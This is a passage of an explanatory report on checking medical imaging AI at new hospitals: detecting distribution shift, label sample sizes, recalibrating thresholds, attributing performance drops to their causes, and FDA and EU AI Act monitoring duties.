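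Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests a new batch every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year when nothing has changed. A stricter level reduces them but makes real shifts harder to detect. In the European Union, manufacturers have to monitor their medical devices after sale. Koch and colleagues propose investigating a detected shift rather than correcting for it automatically.

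There is little research on monitoring VLMs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting failing medical AI, notes that most work on shifts detects them without measuring their effect on performance. It lists monitoring language models and VLMs as a direction for future work. Guan and Zhou's study, one of the few direct tests, used a contrastive model, which gives a probability for every image, and showed that a VLM's own image embeddings can serve as the features for a shift test.

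Generative models are harder to monitor because many return only "present" or "absent". Yu and colleagues point out that the standard methods for judging a model's uncertainty need a score to rank or threshold. Without one, a hospital can't use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or Guan and Zhou's indicator. It can still use a chi-squared test to compare its counts of each answer with the reference hospital's, as Rabanser and colleagues did with classifiers. It can also run a feature test with a separate encoder, which doesn't involve the VLM.

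Counting a model's positive answers can reveal a severe failure, such as MedGemma's on PadChest, where it named no findings when asked about all six together. Findings were much rarer there than in Boston, so a hospital would expect fewer positive answers, but a model that gave false alarms at the reference hospital should still give some at the new one. With a flagged share of zero, the prevalence formula gives an impossible negative value, so something other than prevalence must have changed.

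A model's verdicts can also shift because of a change in the wording of the question or in the program that turns the model's text into "present" or "absent". For example, the program that Yu and colleagues used for MedGemma counted a report that called the whole image normal as a statement about every finding. A change in such a rule, or a vendor's update to the model, would shift the verdicts even if the patients and scanners stayed the same. Yu and colleagues therefore fixed the exact version of each model, and their procedure calls for new local labels whenever the model, the hospital or the format of the question changes.

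A related weakness of feature tests is that they could react to differences in storage or file handling, since a model's embeddings can reveal which folder an OpenI image came from. When Bouaziz and colleagues tried to suppress this information, the method that removed most of it also reduced the model's performance the most.

### When only the labelling changes

All of these tests use images or the model's answers on them, so they cannot detect a shift when two hospitals have the same patients and scanners but label their studies differently. For example, the NIH and Kaggle competition pneumonia labels barely agree on the radiographs that the two datasets share, but every test would report no shift on those images.

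Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for changed labelling without assumptions about how it changed, and say someone may have to relabel part of the data. To find such a change, they advise reconstructing how each dataset was collected and annotated. This is only partly possible for OpenI. The NLM team described how its annotators treated hedged findings, but researchers have since made other labels from the same reports. Yu and colleagues' records for OpenI do not show how uncertain or unmentioned findings became "present" or "absent". They have this information for MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, but would have to relabel the OpenI reports to recover it.

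A hospital that wants a report-writing model can use its own archived reports to detect part of the shift in advance. It can count how often its radiologists write "possible" or "cannot exclude", or leave a finding out, and compare these counts with the model's training reports. Wording alone doesn't show whether two radiologists would call the same image pneumonia. To check that, the hospital needs its own radiologists to label some of the images.

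## What can a hospital establish with a small set of its own labels?

A few hundred labelled radiographs can show a hospital whether a model misses too many patients, and often how to correct it. They are much less useful for explaining why the model went wrong. The number of labelled patients who have the finding matters most.

### How many labels a check needs

To estimate a sensitivity of about *s* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

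$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

patients who have the finding. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, that means 139 patients. If the hospital labels studies at random, it has to divide this number by the prevalence. The table uses the pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai and in OpenI:

| Margin around a sensitivity of 0.90 | Patients with pneumonia | Random studies at 34.2% prevalence | Random studies at 1.0% prevalence |
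|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | 100 | 3,500 |
| 0.05 | 139 | 410 | 13,900 |
| 0.03 | 385 | 1,130 | 38,500 |

Labelling 13,900 radiographs at one minute each would take a radiologist almost six working weeks. A common rule of thumb, cited in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), leads to similar numbers. It requires at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller of the two groups, which at OpenI's pneumonia rate means 10,000 to 20,000 randomly chosen studies.

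A test on a few dozen cases can miss a large drop in accuracy. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes LuAna, a set of classifiers that will help general practitioners in Brazil read chest X-rays. One phase of its testing covered 30 cases in real time and found no statistically significant differences. With 30 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a large drop.

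### Looking for the sick instead of sampling at random

A hospital can avoid most of the labeling by searching its archive for patients whose reports mention the finding. It could then label 139 patients with pneumonia and 139 without, or 278 instead of 13,900. Using equal numbers doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, as long as each group resembles the hospital's own patients with or without pneumonia. If the group without pneumonia included only healthy people, the specificity would look too good, as in the tuberculosis tests.

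Any figure that combines the two groups needs reweighting. Let π be the hospital's true prevalence, *n*₁ and *n*₀ the numbers of labelled patients with and without the finding, and ℓ any quantity measured for each patient, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average for the hospital's real mix of patients is

$$\bar{\ell}_\pi=\frac{\pi}{n_1}\sum_{\text{with}}\ell_i+\frac{1-\pi}{n_0}\sum_{\text{without}}\ell_i$$

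Suppose the model flags 125 of the 139 patients with pneumonia and 14 of the 139 without it. In the sample, 90% of its flags are right. At a prevalence of 1.0%, each patient without pneumonia has to count 99 times as much as each patient with it, so only 8% of the flags are right. The 8% is a rough estimate because, with 139 negatives, the true specificity could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, which puts the share of correct flags between 6% and 15%. Patients without pneumonia are easy to find, so a hospital should label several hundred of them.

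Akhtar and colleagues used these weights to restate their models' scores at prevalences from 5% to 50%. They warn that reweighting changes only the proportions of positive and negative cases. It does not correct for labelled patients being sicker than the patients the model will be used on.

Choosing images by the model's output, for example 200 that it flagged and 200 that it cleared, works well for estimating what fraction of flags are correct but badly for estimating sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model flags 1,070 patients, including 80 of the 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%. A radiologist who reads the 400 images will find about 15 cases among the flagged ones and probably none or one among the cleared ones. Each cleared image in the sample represents about 45 patients, so the estimated sensitivity is 100% if the sample contains no missed case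 and 64% if it contains one.

The labels are also uncertain. In an experiment that Van Calster and colleagues describe, seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, half of which a model had flagged. All seven agreed on 52 images. Agreement might be higher in a random sample, which would contain fewer doubtful images. Still, a hospital that relies on one reader is partly measuring how much the model agrees with that reader.

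### A new threshold or new probabilities

If a model still ranks patients well but misses too many of them, the hospital can lower the operating threshold. LuAna's results show when this would help. The developers tested it on their own validation data and on 1,092 other X-rays:

| Finding | AUROC, own data | AUROC, external | Sensitivity, own data | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, own data | Specificity, external |
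|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.77 | 0.81 | 88% | 55% | 49% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 92% | 80% | 70% | 92% |
| Consolidation | 0.78 | 0.92 | 84% | 95% | 57% | 70% |

For atelectasis, LuAna ranked external patients slightly better than internal ones but missed almost half of the cases. A lower threshold would catch more of them, with some loss of specificity. Consolidation doesn't need this change, so the hospital has to set a separate threshold for each finding. Bueno da Silva and colleagues locked the thresholds throughout their trial in nine Brazilian cities. This keeps the trial interpretable because every patient gets the same system, but a city with an unsuitable threshold can't change it until the trial ends.

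A hospital can estimate a new threshold's sensitivity more precisely when it has more labeled patients with the finding. If it has 40 such patients and picks a threshold that catches 38 of them, it can expect that threshold to catch between 83% and 98% of future patients with the finding. With 200 patients and a threshold that catches 190, the range is 91% to 97%. The hospital also needs separate labels to test the threshold, because it chose the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity on the first set.

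A threshold is enough if doctors see only "positive" or "negative". If they act on the probability itself, the probability has to be right. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a clinic that suggests a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 10% or more: a model that overestimates the risk will send many men for biopsies they don't need. The usual remedy is to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, on local labels and convert every probability *p* into a new one, *p*′:

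$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first number raises or lowers all the probabilities, and the second pulls them towards the middle or pushes them towards the extremes. If only the prevalence has changed, *b* is 1 and the hospital needs to estimate only *a*, which takes the fewest labels. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, was close to this case. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but its AUROC did not get systematically worse. Cutting each patient's odds of death to about a third would have roughly corrected the average by the end of that period.

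Neither remedy can fix a model that ranks patients badly, with one exception. If one of a hospital's two scanners inflates every score, the combined ranking is poor even though the ranking within each scanner is good. Recalibrating the scores from each scanner separately corrects the combined ranking.

If a VLM returns only "present" or "absent", the hospital can estimate only how often each answer is right, using methods such as those Yu and colleagues compared.

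### Dividing a drop by its cause

When a model makes more errors than it did at its original hospital, the remedy depends on the cause. Sometimes the new patients are harder to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models. The models' median AUROC fell from 0.76 on their development data to 0.64 elsewhere. The new patients came mostly from clinical trials and were more alike. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so the mix of patients explained about a third of the drop.

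Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a rise in average error into three parts. Let *P* be the mix of images at the old hospital and *Q* the mix at the new one. Let *R*ₚ(*x*) be the model's average error on images like *x* under the old hospital's labels, and *R*_Q(*x*) its error under the new hospital's. They also define a shared mix *S*, which favours images that are common at both hospitals: its density is proportional to *pq*/(*p*+*q*), where *p* and *q* are the densities at the two hospitals. Then

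$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar images}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed link}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar images}}$$

The first and last parts come from different patients or images, and the middle part from a changed link between image and label. Here is an invented example with three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share, old hospital | Share, new hospital | Shared mix | Error, old hospital | Error, new hospital |
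|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 40% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Hazy | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| After chest surgery | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 50% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 26% |

The error rises by 18 points, from 8% to 26%. With the old hospital's labels, the error on the shared mix of images is 10%, so 2 points come from a larger share of hazy images, on which the model already made more errors. With the new hospital's labels, the error on the same mix is 15%, so another 5 points come from a changed link between images and labels, perhaps because the new hospital's radiologists diagnose pneumonia on hazy images more readily. The remaining 11 points come mostly from surgical patients, who were absent from the training data. Cai and colleagues suggest giving hard images more weight in training to address the first cause, collecting new labels or adding a missing input for the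 second, and gathering examples of the unfamiliar patients for the third.

Real images don't divide cleanly into three kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart. Each image from the old hospital gets a weight that rises with its estimated probability of having come from the new one, and images from the new hospital are weighted by the reverse rule. The images that count most are those the classifier can't assign to either hospital.

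This is a serious obstacle for chest X-rays. Networks recognise a radiograph's hospital so easily that almost no shared images are left to compare, and the method is not valid without them. A hospital could instead describe each patient more coarsely, for example by age, diagnosis or the model's own features, but then any difference the description leaves out is counted in the "changed link" part.

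Cai and colleagues' test on satellite images shows how much the features matter. An ordinary classifier lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images, almost all of it from unfamiliar or harder features. They then trained a second classifier with the adversarial method that Bouaziz and colleagues tried on radiographs, which hides an image's source. This one also lost about 7 points, but 5.3 of them came from a change in how the features related to the labels.

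The method is also imprecise with small samples. If the hospital in the example labels 200 random images, about 160 will be of kinds that both hospitals share. The estimate of 5 points from the changed link then has a margin of error of about 5 points, even if the old hospital's figures are exact. The method also requires a measure that averages over individual patients, such as the error rate, so it does not directly apply to F1 or to AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

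### Sharing the blame among several changes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with a related difficulty: when two things change at once, the effect of each depends on which changes first. Suppose the new hospital had no surgical patients, and 40% of its images were clear and 60% hazy:

| What changes | Average error | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 0 |
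| Only the mix of images | 14% | 6 |
| Only the labels | 11% | 3 |
| Both | 23% | 15 |

If the mix changes first, it accounts for 6 points and the labels for the other 9. If the labels change first, they account for 3 and the mix for 12. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly, averages over the possible orders, which gives 9 points for the mix and 6 for the labels. With more causes, such as age, scanner and labelling, the method averages over every order in which they could change.

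The method needs a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show that the same data and the same drop can fit two explanations, one in which the label shapes the image and one in which the image determines the label, and that data alone generally cannot show which is right. The method also requires every kind of patient at the new hospital to occur at the old one. The surgical patients would not meet this requirement, but Cai and colleagues' version counts them as a separate part of the drop.

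Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four in the South. They had deliberately left many older patients out of the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients. So 250 labels can be enough to spot a large shift in one recorded variable. Radiographs are harder, because most differences between hospitals are in the pixels.

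*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, which splits a drop in performance into a part due to changes in the patients and a part due to changes in the outcomes, then searches for subgroups in which either part is large. Before the search, an expert has to choose the smallest subgroup size and the smallest drop worth finding. With 200 labels, a subgroup of 5% has 10 patients. If the model is wrong on 35% of them, the standard error is 15 points, as large as the change on hazy images in the example. With so few labels, a hospital can look for failures only in large groups that it names in advance.

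### One test, or a test every year

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that good results at one or two other hospitals are too little evidence that a model will work at the next one. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and patients, equipment and care all change over time. A model that uses information about how a hospital works perhaps shouldn't generalise at all. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past data, run it silently alongside normal care, fine-tune it on data the hospital collects, and repeat the test regularly. After criticism of its sepsis model, Epic announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

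Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards, but they want more external tests. Good results from dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, goes further and treats external validation as a primary safety requirement, with results reported separately for each site.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip fracture model whose weakness a purely local test could miss. Its AUROC was 0.78 on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. It fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. The model would have passed a local test for as long as the hospitals kept the same scanners and routines. Repeating the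 test after a change would catch the problem, but only once patients had been examined under the new conditions. An external test could have revealed the failure before anyone used the model.

How widely a model needs to be tested can depend on where it will be used. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a framework for hospitals that adopt AI, recommends a test on later local patients and then a silent trial for a model that will stay at one hospital. Tests at other hospitals become important when the model will be used elsewhere. By that standard, a model fine-tuned on OpenI for use in Indiana needs to be tested there, and it also needs tests at other hospitals if it will be offered to them.

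Cost is the main objection to repeated testing, but a shortage of cases can also limit it. A hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year and finds pneumonia in 1% of them sees 50 cases. It would need almost three years to collect 139 cases, however much it spent on labelling, and it might replace its scanner in that time.

Hospitals without radiologists cannot label their own X-rays, yet they often have the most to gain from a model. LuAna is meant to help places with few specialists, but its developers relied on chest radiologists at a large São Paulo hospital to read 586 X-rays twice. Hospitals that use the same model could share radiologists to do the labeling and pool their cases. Pooling would solve the shortage of cases but could hide a failure at one small hospital.

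Testing also becomes harder once doctors start using the model. If radiologists see its answer before they write their reports, labels taken from those reports will tend to agree with it, and its measured accuracy will rise even if the model has not improved. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on clinical prediction with AI, says that hospitals have to repeat their tests, but that testing after deployment has its own difficulties. A hospital can guard against inflated accuracy by having radiologists read a small random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer.

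### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for papers that develop or test prediction models, requires clear definitions of the population, context and methods, references to competing models, and a reason for building another, according to Mansmann in *BMC Medicine*. Both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, a standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, require authors to describe where their data came from and under what conditions their accuracy claims hold, according to *TRIAGE*. A paper that followed these rules would at least state which OpenI patients it used and whether the test was internal. As Yu and colleagues point out, the rules do not cover how a hospital should check a model that someone else built.

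The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI on 18 August 2026. The paper sets no requirements, but the FDA used it to request comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, the proposed framework would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A VLM that clears radiographs alone would presumably rate higher on independence than one that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct. The FDA has also made guidance on AI a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

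Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting in which the system will work, to the extent that its purpose requires. A developer who trained a high-risk model on OpenI alone would struggle to show that the data reflect the setting of an intensive care unit in Spain.

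These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and left the data duties unchanged for systems with the earlier deadline. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, reports that the political deal behind the amendment also aimed to remove double regulation. The amended text therefore determines how much of the Act will apply to a radiology model directly and how much through medical device law.

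Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system, which would include hospitals, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. How often a European hospital must test its model, and on how many patients, may therefore depend largely on those instructions.
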